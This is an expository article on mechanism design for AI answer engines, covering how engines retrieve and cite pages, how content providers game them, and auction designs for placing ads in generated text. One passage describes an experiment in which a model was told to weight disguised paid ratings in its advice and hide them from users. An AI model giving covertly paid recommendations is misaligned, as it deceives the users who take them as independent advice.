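# Mechanism design for AI answer engines facing strategic content providers

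## How answer engines choose sources and what providers want from them

An answer engine retrieves web pages, has a language model write an answer from them, and usually cites some of them. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search all work roughly this way. A provider is anyone who publishes content that an engine may use, such as a newspaper, shop, blogger, or brand. Most providers want the engine to use their pages and credit them visibly, since a person who gets a written answer may never look at a list of search results. Many have therefore begun rewriting their content so that answer engines use or cite it more, a practice known in the trade as generative engine optimization (GEO).

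Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a good collective result. For answer engines, the question is whether an engine can choose, use and credit sources so that a provider does best by publishing honest, useful content.

### From a query to a citation

Suppose someone types "best earbuds for running". A small headphone maker has a product page on the subject, and a large brand, a review magazine, a shop and a forum also have pages about it.

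The engine may not search, because the language model can answer from what it learned in training. By default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the model chooses whether to search based on the prompt. How often it searches varies a good deal. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports one set-up in which ChatGPT ran no search in 57.8% of repetitions. In another study, Google displayed an AI Overview for 13.7% of trending queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Without a search, the engine can still name a famous brand from its training, but it has no freshly retrieved page to cite and is unlikely to be able to name a small maker.

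If the model does search, it writes its own queries. Google's guide for website owners calls this "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a weedy lawn might turn into "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed the same step in ChatGPT by sending 651 questions about US home internet to one of its small models through OpenAI's API. The model split each question into about four keyword-style queries. It added the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not named to 28%. So the headphone maker has to match queries written by the model rather than by the user.

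The search tool then returns candidate pages from an index. In the version that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offers to developers, each result has a title, an address and a snippet, and the model can reword its query and try again if the results aren't good enough. The engine ranks the candidates, often reranking them with a slower, more careful method, and puts text from the best ones into the model's context, the material the model reads before writing. Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links to particular passages.

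Answer engines don't cite most of the pages they read. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this decline comes from the order in which the model sees the pages, regardless of their content. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini model showed no such effect.

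Martinez writes the whole sequence as a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(engine searches) × Pr(page retrieved, given a search) × Pr(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the engine searches 42% of the time and retrieves the maker's earbuds page in half of those searches. If the page always ranks first, and the 43.8% citation rate from home internet carries over to earbuds, the chance of a citation is 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.438, or about 9%. At ranks 11 to 20 it is about 0.7%. These are rough estimates, not forecasts, because the figures come from different set-ups, but the chances multiply in the same way generally. A page that the search never returns gets no citation, however well it reads. A rewrite that raises the chance of citation after retrieval by a quarter but cuts the chance of retrieval by a third leaves the provider worse off.

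### What the headphone maker can do

The maker could test its earbuds on runners and publish the results, which would cost money and give readers new information. This is a substantive improvement, meaning a change that makes a page more useful or more accurate. Google advises site owners to make this kind of change and, in its guide, prefers a first-hand review to a summary of other sites.

It could also rephrase the page so that the title and opening paragraph directly answer the question about running. Google tells site owners that they don't need to write in a special way for AI systems. But Chen and Koudas found that, among pages of the same website, those with a paragraph close in meaning to the questions people ask received more citations from both Gemini and ChatGPT. This finding conflicts with Google's advice less than it seems to, because the paragraphs matched the questions in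 meaning, not exact wording. Rephrasing can also help the reader, for example by moving the eight-hour battery life from the bottom of the page to the top, but repeating "best earbuds for running" in every heading does not.

Or the maker could invent claims. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) uses a similar product page as an example. A rewrite of that page can highlight battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each bud, all of which a checker can find in the original. It can also add "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading", which the original doesn't support. Such additions are gaming, which means changing a page to raise its standing with the engine without making it more useful or accurate.

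Martinez proposes four tests for an acceptable rewrite: the facts and their qualifications stay true, the statistics and reviews are verifiable, the text contains no hidden commands to the model, and the provider discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly. Invented endorsements fail, but empty rephrasing can pass all four because the tests screen for dishonesty, not for whether the page is useful to readers.

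### Games, mechanisms and welfare

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant chooses an action and each participant's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own.

In a hypothetical game, five equally good pages divide 100 points of visible credit for an answer, so each gets a citation share of 20 points. Each provider can rewrite its page in a way that adds nothing for the reader but doubles the page's weight in the division and lowers the provider's payoff by 5 points. If only the headphone maker rewrites, it gets two-sixths of the credit, about 33 points, for a net payoff of about 28. If all five rewrite, each still gets 20 points but nets 15. A maker that stays out while the other four rewrite gets one-ninth of the credit, about 11 points. Each provider does better by rewriting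 whatever its rivals do, so in the only Nash equilibrium all five rewrite and end up worse off than if none had.

Provider welfare is what providers earn in exposure or money, minus their costs. In this game it falls from 100 points to 75. User welfare is how well the answers serve the people who ask. It stays the same here because the five pages are still equally good, but it would also fall if providers added invented claims.

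The two kinds of welfare affect each other over time. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example with eight users and two creators on a platform that recommends content. Five users prefer the first creator's work and three prefer the second's. A creator with fewer than four users quits. If the platform matches all users with their favourite, the second creator leaves, and that creator's three users must use work they like much less. If the platform instead sends the second creator one user who likes both creators almost equally, both creators stay and users as a group are better off in the long run. Similarly, an answer engine that optimizes only its current answer can lose sources it needs for later ones.

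A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies which actions participants can take and what outcome follows from each combination of actions. The designer wants rules under which self-interested choices lead to the outcome the designer intends. An answer engine's mechanism includes its ranking method and its attribution rule, which divides citations among sources. The designer's problem in the small game above is that the rule gives extra weight to a rewrite that doesn't benefit readers.

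The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits and the other sees the commitment before responding. The engine is a natural leader, since it can announce a rule and let providers adapt. Google does this loosely when it publishes guidance. In November 2026 it added a documentation page, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, on how it picks links for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) covered the page for search marketers in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Xu and colleagues reverse the order. In each round of their game, the provider sees the engine's previous defence and commits to a way of rewriting, and the engine then compares the old and new versions of the page and adjusts.

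### Two meanings of "incentive compatible"

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest behaviour is each participant's best choice. The strong version requires this whatever the others do, while a weaker one requires it only when the others are honest too. Honest behaviour means different things for advertisers and unpaid sources.

Suppose a click from a runner is worth $2 to a headphone maker, and only the maker knows this. An auction in which advertisers report such values is incentive compatible if reporting $2 serves the maker at least as well as reporting $1 or $3. This became a practical matter in sponsored search, where firms bid for places beside search results, long before answer engines existed. Boutilier and colleagues informally state the general result behind it, the revelation principle: if any mechanism can achieve the designer's goal, so can one in which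 participants are asked for their private information and report it truthfully.

For its product page, the headphone maker chooses how much to spend on testing and what to write, and isn't asked to report any such number. An engine is incentive compatible for this unpaid source if honest, useful writing earns the maker more, after costs, than padding or invention would. An engine could run a truthful auction for its advertising slots and still reward made-up endorsements in the text above them.

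This is much harder to achieve, for a start because the engine cannot see quality. In Xu and colleagues' model each page *i* has a hidden quality *q* and a hidden level of manipulation *m*, and the engine's choice of citations follows a score:

vᵢ = β·qᵢ − α·mᵢ + bᵢ

Here β is the weight on quality, α is the strength of the engine's defence, and b is noise. A page's chance of a citation is e^vᵢ divided by the sum of the same term over all candidates, so a rise of 0.69 in a page's score doubles its weight against the rest, as the rewrite did in the small game. The engine is meant to reward *q* alone, but it has only the text, and either an expert or someone imitating one may have written a confident, well-organised page. Waiting for the results seldom helps, because the engine does not find out, for example, that the earbuds fell out eight kilometres into a run. Boutilier and colleagues point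 out that a buyer's satisfaction with a recommended product depends on how it serves them over time, which the platform often cannot observe.

The other difficulty is payment. An auctioneer decides who gets the slot and what they pay, and can set the price so that lying is unprofitable. An engine that pays nothing can reward providers only with exposure. Under the terms described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, owners can keep their sites out of the company's AI search features, but sites that opt out get no traffic or impressions from them. When exposure is the only reward, every reward also changes the answer. To reward a maker for running an expensive test, the engine has to show the maker's page more, whether or not a given reader needs it. It also can't fine a provider for lying. About the worst it can do is drop the page, which may not deter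 a provider who can put up another one the next day.

Providers also want different things from exposure. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems (2026)* distinguishes publishers who edit their content to climb a ranked list from those who edit it to win attribution in a generated answer. A shop may be satisfied if the answer names its product without a link, but a newspaper that depends on visits to its site is not.

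### What gaming costs

Providers waste effort, as in the game with five rewrites. Some also pay for changes that may not work even when nobody else makes them, such as the block of frequently asked questions that consultants often recommend. Chen and Koudas found that pages with such a block had 18.1% more citations when compared across websites, but 3.4% fewer when compared with other pages of the same website, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap across websites is probably because successful sites happen to use these blocks more. The comparison is observational, so it cannot rule out a benefit for some pages, but it gives the headphone maker little reason to buy a block.

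Answer engines spend resources on defending against manipulation. Google, for example, runs systems to block spam, and its AI features depend on them. But the harm to good sources may be a bigger drawback than the spending. If the pages with the most promotional polish are also generally the better pages, penalising polish pushes good sources down. In Xu and colleagues' model, the engine's optimal penalty on manipulation shrinks as the correlation between quality and manipulation rises, and it is zero above a certain threshold.

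Users get worse answers when providers rewrite their pages to influence the engine. Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds of this rewriting for shopping queries, using an engine whose model had been warned about manipulation. The rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful than they were without any rewriting.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theorists can prove from assumed payoffs that honesty is the best choice, or that everyone ends up gaming, but they cannot show by proof that real providers face those payoffs. In experiments with language models, researchers can change one page and keep everything else fixed, which makes cause and effect clear. However, many of these experiments give the model a fixed list of pages, often five, and so measure only the last factor in the product above. Audits of deployed engines cover the real search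 step, but the engines keep changing, and well-cited pages differ from ignored ones in many ways. For claims about clicks or income, Martinez gives the top grade to randomized field trials, or close substitutes with traffic logs and controls. Up to mid-July 2026, the survey found strong evidence that rewriting a page the engine has already retrieved can change the answer, but found no technique with a stable effect on retrieval or visits across engines.

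## Paid placement in theory, from search auctions to generated answers

Search engines have sold advertising by auction for about 25 years, and economists understand those auctions well. Each advertiser's only private information is the value it places on a click, and the engine can charge money. Selling placement in an answer engine is harder, because the engine is selling influence over text that a language model writes. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have proposed several auctions for such text, most with a proof that honest bidding is an advertiser's best choice. The proofs depend on assumptions about clicks, the model and what advertisers can hide, and some of these assumptions are much stronger than any that a search auction needs.

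### Search auctions

In a search auction, advertisers bid an amount per click and the engine fills the slots from the top down in order of bid. In the usual format, the generalized second-price auction (GSP), each winner pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. In practice, search engines multiply each bid by a quality score, which began as an estimate of how likely people are to click the ad. The example here omits the quality score.

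Suppose two slots bring 10 and 9 clicks a day. A large headphone brand values a click at $10, a small maker at $4 and a shop at $2. If all three bid these values, the brand gets the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns 10 × (10 − 4) = $60. If the brand bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns 9 × (10 − 2) = $72. It loses one click but saves $2 on each of the other nine. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007) showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that truthful bidding is generally not an equilibrium of GSP.

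The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which three economists developed separately between 1961 and 1973, fixes this by charging each winner what the other bidders lose because it takes part. Without the brand, the maker would move up and gain one click, worth $4, and the shop would get the second slot, worth 9 × 2 = $18. So the brand pays 4 + 18 = $22 and earns 100 − 22 = $78. If it drops to the second slot, it displaces only the shop, pays $18 and earns 90 − 18 = $72. The brand has no reason to misstate its value, because its bid affects which slot it gets but not the price of that slot, which depends only on the other bids.

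GSP advertisers can reach the same outcome by shading their bids. If the maker bids $2.20 rather than $4, the brand pays $22 for the top slot, as it would under VCG, and nobody gains by changing a bid. Edelman and colleagues found that an ascending version of the auction has exactly one equilibrium, which gives everyone the VCG payoffs. Borgers, Cox and colleagues (2007) showed in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions* that the ordinary version has many Nash equilibria, some of them inefficient. In the example, bids of $2.10 from the brand, $4 from the maker and $2 from the shop are also an equilibrium, but they put the maker on top and reduce the total value of the clicks from $136 to $130.

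Still, Varian's *Position Auctions* (2005; journal version 2007) found that Nash equilibria describe the prices in Google's ad auction reasonably well. An auction can work without being truthful, at least if advertisers know roughly what each slot brings and can keep adjusting their bids. That knowledge is much harder to get when a model writes a new answer every time.

### Why a higher bid must never buy less

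The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1981 which auctions can be made truthful, meaning that bidding honestly is optimal. A payment rule that achieves this exists if and only if raising a bid, with the other bids held fixed, never reduces what the bidder gets. This condition is called monotonicity.

An auction can't make honest bidding the best choice for every advertiser if raising a bid can reduce the clicks it wins. For example, an auction might give an advertiser 10 clicks for a bid of $3 per click but only 8 for a bid of $5. An advertiser that values each click at $5 will bid honestly only if the 10 clicks cost at least $10 more in total than the 8, since the two extra clicks are worth $10 to it. An advertiser that values each click at $3 will bid honestly only if the 10 clicks cost at most $6 more, so no prices can make both bid honestly.

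When the condition holds, it also fixes the price. If a bid of z brings x(z) clicks, and a bid of zero costs nothing, then the total payment for a bid of b is

p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz

The brand in the example gets no clicks if it bids below $2, 9 clicks between $2 and $4, and 10 above $4. The integral of clicks up to its bid of $10 is 9 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 78, so it pays 100 − 78 = $22, which is again the VCG price.

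The formula requires the auctioneer to know how many clicks the advertiser would have received at every lower bid. This is easy for a list of slots, but for generated text the auctioneer has to predict the clicks from answers that the model never generated.

### What text changes

Ausubel (2025), in *Auction Design for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Sponsored Search*, argues that people who get a written answer will increasingly ignore sponsored links above it, so advertisers will want to bid for influence on the answer itself. He tried this with ChatGPT, asking for a one-day plan for Annapolis, Maryland, for a conservative, childless couple in their fifties. He imagined bids of $8 from a historic house and a hotel, and $12 from a restaurant, a Chuck E. Cheese's and a nudist club. He turned the bids into ratings of 9 and 10 from a supposedly independent reviewer, rated everything else 7, and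 told the model to base 40% of its advice on the ratings.

The hotel, the house and the restaurant replaced places that the model had recommended when there was no advertising. The nudist club and Chuck E. Cheese's did not appear, although no one had bid more than they did. Leaving them out was sensible for the couple, but it shows how weakly a bid can be tied to what the advertiser gets. The model was also instructed not to mention the ratings, so a user would have mistaken paid advice for the engine's own.

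An ad's effect also depends on where it sits and what is near it. In *Truthful by Omission*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant comparing running shoes, where a shoe ad fits better in the product comparison than in a note on delivery. Readers start at the top and leave once they click something, so an ad near the beginning takes some clicks from the ads below it. Under these conditions, an advertiser who bids more can get fewer clicks.

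In one of their cases, three ads compete for at most two places. Ad B can appear only in the first passage, A only in the second and C only in the third. A reader who reaches an ad clicks it with probability 30% for B, 80% for A and 90% for C. B bids 2 and C bids 1. The platform picks the ads with the best combined score, which ignores their order. When A bids 1.07, the platform picks A and C, and A comes first and gets a click 80% of the time. When A bids 1.08, the platform picks A and B. B now comes first, and the reader goes on to A only if they don't click B, so A's chance of a click falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Because a higher bid lowers A's chance of a click, the auction violates Myerson's condition, and no payment rule can make it truthful.

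### The first auctions for generated text

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) let bids influence every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at a time. Each advertiser submits a single bid and has its own language model, perhaps instructed to promote a resort. Every advertiser's model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The platform averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids, and picks the next token at random according to the averaged probabilities. If two advertisers bid $3 and $1 and their models give "beach" probabilities of 40% and 80%, its averaged probability is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8) / 4 = 50%.

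Advertisers care about the finished ad, and few could say what a change in one token's probability is worth to them, so the design assumes very little about their preferences. An advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if the first puts every token at least as close to the probability its own model assigns, without crossing to the other side of it. If the model assigns two tokens 60% and 40%, the advertiser prefers 70/30 to 80/20, but the assumption doesn't settle whether it prefers 50/50 to 80/20.

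Dütting and colleagues prove that two modest requirements imply monotonicity. An advertiser should pay more exactly when its bid gets it a better distribution, and whether a higher bid does so should not depend on what others bid. The weighted average is monotone, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities is not, though it is an equally natural choice given how developers train language models. In their counterexample, two advertisers both want a certain token to have a 50% probability, but equal bids raise it to 56%.

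The weighted average also has a second-price rule. The platform first draws a random number. Given that number, the output switches at some threshold bid from a token the advertiser's model would produce less often to one it would produce more often. The advertiser pays the threshold if its bid reaches it and nothing otherwise. Suppose two advertisers each bid $1 and each one's model assigns all its probability to a different token. If the random number puts the first advertiser's threshold at $0.25, its token appears and it pays 25 cents. If the threshold is $2.33, the rival's token appears and the first advertiser pays nothing.

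In a test of the averaging on a version of Google's Bard model, the output shifted smoothly between advertising an invented airline and an invented resort as the bids changed. It advertised both when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. When two competing hotels, "Beta Resort" and "Gamma Hotel", bid equally, the output advertised "Gamma Resort", which was neither of them.

The guarantee covers only bids and assumes the platform knows the advertisers' models. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misreport its model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, argue that the auction is easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. They also point out that an advertiser might pay for every word of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then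 lose the token that would have named its airline.

A platform can run the auction first and pass the result to the model as an instruction, instead of letting bids influence the model's word choice directly. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the auction gives each ad a prominence score, and the model writes a summary that gives the ads attention in proportion to their scores. A separate predictor estimates the clicks each ad will get at a given prominence, so the auction requires no other information about how the model writes.

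The system is truthful if a higher bid brings more prominence, more prominence brings more expected clicks, and the click predictor is right on average. Advertisers then pay according to Myerson's formula, with predicted clicks in place of x. The platform controls the first condition. The second is a property of the language model, and Dubey and colleagues concede that they have no mathematical definition of a reader's attention and suggest testing it on panels of people.

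In one case, prominence is an ad's share of a word limit. Longer ads get more clicks, but each extra word adds less than the one before. If clicks grow with the share raised to a power β below 1, the best allocation gives each ad a share proportional to its expected value (bid × click rate × a discount for position) raised to the power 1/(1 − β). In an example about golf lessons with β = ½ and 60 words, three ads with nearly equal bids and click rates got 25, 20 and 15 words. When the third ad's value was much lower, the split was 35, 25 and 0.

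On 1,000 invented queries, this allocation produced more click value than giving every ad equal space or showing full-length ads until the space ran out. The advantage shrank as the word limit grew and compression mattered less. The clicks were calculated with a formula that scores a summary higher when it overlaps more with the original ad, so the test provides little evidence about real readers.

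In MOSAIC, a mechanism by Soumalias and colleagues, advertisers bid on finished answers. A language model writes several candidate replies, usually with short descriptions of the advertisers in its prompt, and each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate. The platform adds up the values for each reply, adjusts the totals for how likely the ordinary, ad-free model would have been to write it, and draws one reply at random, favouring high totals. A parameter τ sets how strongly the draw favours replies that the ad-free model would be likely to write. As the number of candidates grows, the outcome approaches the best possible trade-off between advertisers' value and closeness to the ad-free model.

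VCG would be the obvious payment rule, but it stays truthful only if the platform finds the exact best outcome, and no one can search all possible replies. MOSAIC uses a different rule that makes honest reporting optimal for any set of candidates, however few. With honest reports, an advertiser's expected gain after payment is

U = τ · log Σ π(y)·e^(r(y)/τ)

where the sum runs over the candidates y, r(y) is the advertiser's value for a candidate, and π(y) is the chance that the platform would have picked it if the advertiser had stayed away.

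Suppose τ = 1 and there are two candidate replies, one neutral and one that praises the headphone maker. Without the maker, the platform would pick the neutral reply 90% of the time and the favourable one 10% of the time. The maker values the neutral reply at 0 and the favourable one at 2. If it reports these values honestly, the chance of the favourable reply rises to 45%. Its expected value is then 0.90 and its expected payment is 0.41, so it keeps 0.49 on average. If it claims to value the favourable reply at 4, the chance rises to 86%, but its expected payment rises to 1.58, leaving the maker only 0.13.

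The guarantee covers honest reporting but does not ensure that advertisers benefit from taking part. An advertiser that values some answers negatively may end up worse off than if no answer were generated, while one that values every candidate answer at zero or more can expect not to lose. In 1,250 runs with Llama 2 and two invented advertisers per query, four candidates written using the advertisers' descriptions came closer to the optimum than 20 written without them. Using the four candidates took about as much computation as five ordinary queries.

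### The designs of 2026

The token auction and the summary auction work only with advertisers' material, so neither compares its output with an ad-free answer. MOSAIC makes that comparison by penalising departures from what the ad-free model would write. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) makes organic content compete explicitly with ads. The platform generates an answer in segments, such as sentences, and each segment draws on either one ad or an organic source such as a Wikipedia page. An ad is eligible only if the expected value of its clicks is at least the value the platform assigns to the organic text.

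This gives each advertiser i its own reserve price, the lowest bid the platform will accept:

rᵢ = f(q₀) / qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the ad's relevance to the question, q₀ is the relevance of the organic source, and f converts organic relevance into a value. An advertiser has to bid more when its ad is less relevant or the organic source is more relevant.

In the main test, about a trip to Hawaii, the organic text had a relevance of 0.80, and the platform valued it at 2 × 0.80^0.8, or about 1.67. An airline with relevance 0.62 therefore had to bid at least 2.70 to qualify, and it bid 3. A restaurant guide with relevance 0.61 needed 2.74 and a skincare brand with relevance 0.49 needed 3.41, but both bid 2 and did not qualify. The platform then chose at random among the organic source and the eligible ads, with better odds for higher bids and higher relevance, and charged Myerson payments.

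Han and Dai prove that honest bidding is optimal whatever other advertisers do, and that no honest advertiser loses by taking part. The proof holds only if click rates are proportional to relevance scores. If people click on irrelevant but tempting ads, the reserve prices and payments are wrong.

Over 100 trials, the version that allows an ad to appear more than once earned 1.64 per ad, against 1.13 for an earlier design that puts an ad in every segment. But it showed 2.15 ads per answer instead of 3, so revenue per answer was about the same, roughly 3.5 against 3.4. The other two versions showed fewer ads and so earned somewhat less per answer than the corresponding earlier designs. Users still benefit from seeing fewer ads, and the answers stayed closer in meaning to ad-free ones, though this closeness doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also set the function f by hand.

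Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, return to individual tokens with a mechanism called LAMA. It avoids the problem of the airline that pays for a sentence and loses its own name, because advertisers value the finished answer and only the final winner settles with the platform. The platform keeps a probability of winning for each advertiser. At each step, it picks an advertiser according to these probabilities, draws the next token from a version of the model tuned to that advertiser's interests, and updates the probabilities. Suppose there are two advertisers, each at 50%, and the next token is "trail". If the first advertiser's version gave that token a 60% probability and the second's gave it 20%, the first advertiser's probability of winning rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. When the answer ends, the platform draws the winner from the final probabilities.

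An advertiser might wait for a favourable point in the answer and then exaggerate the value it reports. To prevent this, the platform records the value each advertiser has reported for the text so far and accepts only new reports that are consistent with that record. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then optimal at every point in the answer, whatever the other advertisers do. Total advertiser value, less a penalty for departing from the ordinary model, is within β·log n of the best possible, where n is the number of advertisers and β is the size of the penalty. With three advertisers, the gap is at most 1.1β. Reducing β towards zero closes the gap but also removes the penalty that protects the user.

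No advertiser could produce these reports itself, because they contain a value for every possible next token. The platform instead learns them from advertising data and submits them on the advertiser's behalf. The guarantee therefore requires the platform's estimates to be exact, and it doesn't cover an advertiser that tries to distort the data used to make them.

In simulations of searches about workouts, vacations and cars, LAMA earned revenue of 0.83. A simpler method, in which each advertiser enters a complete answer in a second-price auction, earned 0.75, and MOSAIC earned 0.53. LAMA scored 66.5 out of 100 for answer quality, against 60.4 for MOSAIC, but a method that edits an ad into an ordinary answer also scored 66.5. A prediction model supplied the value of each ad, so the revenue figures can be used to compare the methods but not to forecast income.

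Click thinning, the method in *Truthful by Omission*, gives bids the least influence over the text. The engine writes the answer and fixes the order of its passages before anyone bids, and the auction only decides which ads to insert. In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) had studied the same problem without fixing the order of the passages. For readers who stop at the first click, they found one method that guarantees about a quarter of the best possible click value but may not be monotone, and another that is monotone but has a weaker guarantee as the number of passages grows. They left open whether a monotone method could have a guarantee that does not weaken with more passages.

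Liu, Liang and colleagues get both by leaving out ads at random, early ones more often than late ones. Suppose two ads each get a click half the time when a reader reaches them. If the platform shows both, the first gets a click 50% of the time and the second 25%. If it keeps the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3, each gets a click 25% of the time. In general, an ad with click rate p has a click probability of p / (1 + the sum of the selected ads' click rates), regardless of its position. The platform can therefore find the best selection exactly and charge VCG-style prices.

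With a refined version of the method, ad A from the earlier case now benefits from a higher bid, getting a click 29% of the time when it bids 1.07 and 74% when it bids 1.08.

Honest bidding is optimal on average over the random omissions and clicks, and the click value is at least half of what the platform could achieve by reordering the passages freely. The bound improves when there are few ads and click rates are low; it is 79% with at most four ads and click rates up to 10%. No method that keeps the passages in order can guarantee more.

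These results assume that the platform knows every ad's click rate in every passage, and that removing one ad doesn't change how people respond to the others. The second assumption is plausible for self-contained inserts but much less so for ads woven into sentences. A platform can test it by comparing how people respond to the other ads when one is randomly omitted and when it is not. On 96 small synthetic auctions with more than one ad, the method averaged between 89% and 96% of the best possible value, depending on the settings, and achieved 64% in the worst case.

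### When advertisers know more about users than the platform does

Most of these designs treat click rates as something the platform knows or can predict. But a running-shoe company may know better than the engine which questions come from people about to buy shoes. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study auctions in which advertisers hold private information about users as well as about their own values. They show that a mechanism that relies only on advertisers' reports cannot always reach the most valuable outcome, even in favourable cases.

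The proposed remedy is to set payments after seeing what users do. If all ads in a slot have the same click rate, charging per click is enough. An advertiser that overstates the click rate can't change how many people click, and honest reports are best for each advertiser as long as the others are honest. If each advertiser has its own click rate, workable per-click payments can again be manipulated. Click rates in generated text seem to normally differ by advertiser, since an ad's click rate depends on how well it fits its passage. These proofs therefore depend heavily on the assumption that click rates are known, probably more than on the assumption about bids.

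### Advertising in answer engines

Companies began selling this kind of advertising before most of the theory existed. Bergemann and colleagues noted in December 2024 that Perplexity had started auctioning sponsored content. By August 2025, according to Ausubel, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot had put advertising into chatbot responses and OpenAI was discussing it for ChatGPT. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said that advertising the specific solution to a user's problem would be ideal. Musk's idea is the closest to the designs above, because payment could affect which product an answer recommends. Ads in a marked box outside the answer raise fewer new problems, and the theory of search auctions largely covers them. The tests of the new designs all used invented ads, simulated clicks or predicted values, so they don't show how a company's users would react to either arrangement.

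### What carries over to unpaid sources

Monotonicity has a direct counterpart for pages that pay nothing. If the headphone maker makes its page more accurate, the engine should not cite it less. A language model could easily violate this, for example by citing a rival page that sounds confident over one that has added an honest warning about fit. As with the ads that take each other's clicks, scoring the better page higher isn't enough, because the provider cares about the credit it receives in the finished answer.

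The VCG idea of charging for harm to others carries over only in part. In the earlier game with five equal pages, a provider that rewrites alone goes from 20 points of credit to about 33, and the other four lose 13 between them. A charge equal to that loss would cancel the gain from an empty rewrite. It would also cancel the gain from an honest product test, because when total credit is fixed, one provider's gain always equals the others' loss. The charge has to account for what readers gain from the test, which the engine generally can't observe.

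An unpaid source also submits no bid and receives no bill to which such a charge could be added. Later sections cover compensation for providers and scoring rules that work without payment.

The largest difference is that an auction only has to get an advertiser to reveal a fact, the value of a click, whereas a provider chooses the quality of its page.

The paid designs have the same problem, because they make honest bids optimal but take the text of the ads as given. In Han and Dai's Hawaii test, the restaurant guide bid 2 against a reserve price of 2.74. Suppose it padded its ad with phrases from the question and raised its relevance score from 0.61 to 0.85. Its reserve price would fall to 1.97, and it would qualify without raising its bid or becoming more useful to the traveller. An auctioneer could recalibrate the scores against clicks and would still collect a payment from the guide.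 An unpaid source that does the same thing has to rewrite its text but makes no payment.

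## Strategic classification and the difference between gaming and improving

Strategic classification is the theory that best fits unpaid sources. It deals with scoring people or items that can change their features, by spending money or effort, to get a better score. Most of its examples come from loans, university admissions and spam, but the headphone maker's choice between testing its earbuds and padding its page has the same structure.

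### Choosing a rule that people will respond to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to predict a student's success, but parents who knew this could buy books that no one reads.

The model is a Stackelberg game. The scorer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each subject according to its features. Each rejected subject then makes the change that gets it accepted with the least effort, if acceptance is worth more than that effort. The scorer wants to classify subjects by their original features, so it picks the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

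In a small example from Braverman and Garg's *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), subjects have scores from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Raising a score costs 1/3 per point and acceptance is worth 1, so nobody raises a score by more than two points. With a pass mark of 50, the unqualified subjects at 48 and 49 get accepted by gaming their scores. With a pass mark of 52, the subjects at 50 and 51 raise their scores enough to pass, the subject at 49 does not, and the scorer makes no mistakes.

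How hard it is to find such a rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if moving from features x to features y costs max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), as when a family with 50 books pays for 50 more. For separable costs, they give an efficient method for learning a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. On review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little.

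In this model every change is gaming, because subjects can't change whether they are qualified. That is too pessimistic for web pages, where a change can also reflect real improvement, as when a manufacturer tests its earbuds and updates its page.

### When a rule can induce real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, let the same feature rise through useful effort or through gaming. In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the web, and the teacher sees only the two marks. The student divides a fixed budget of effort among these activities. If xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j, then feature i has the value

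Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ·xⱼ)

where αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of activity j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns.

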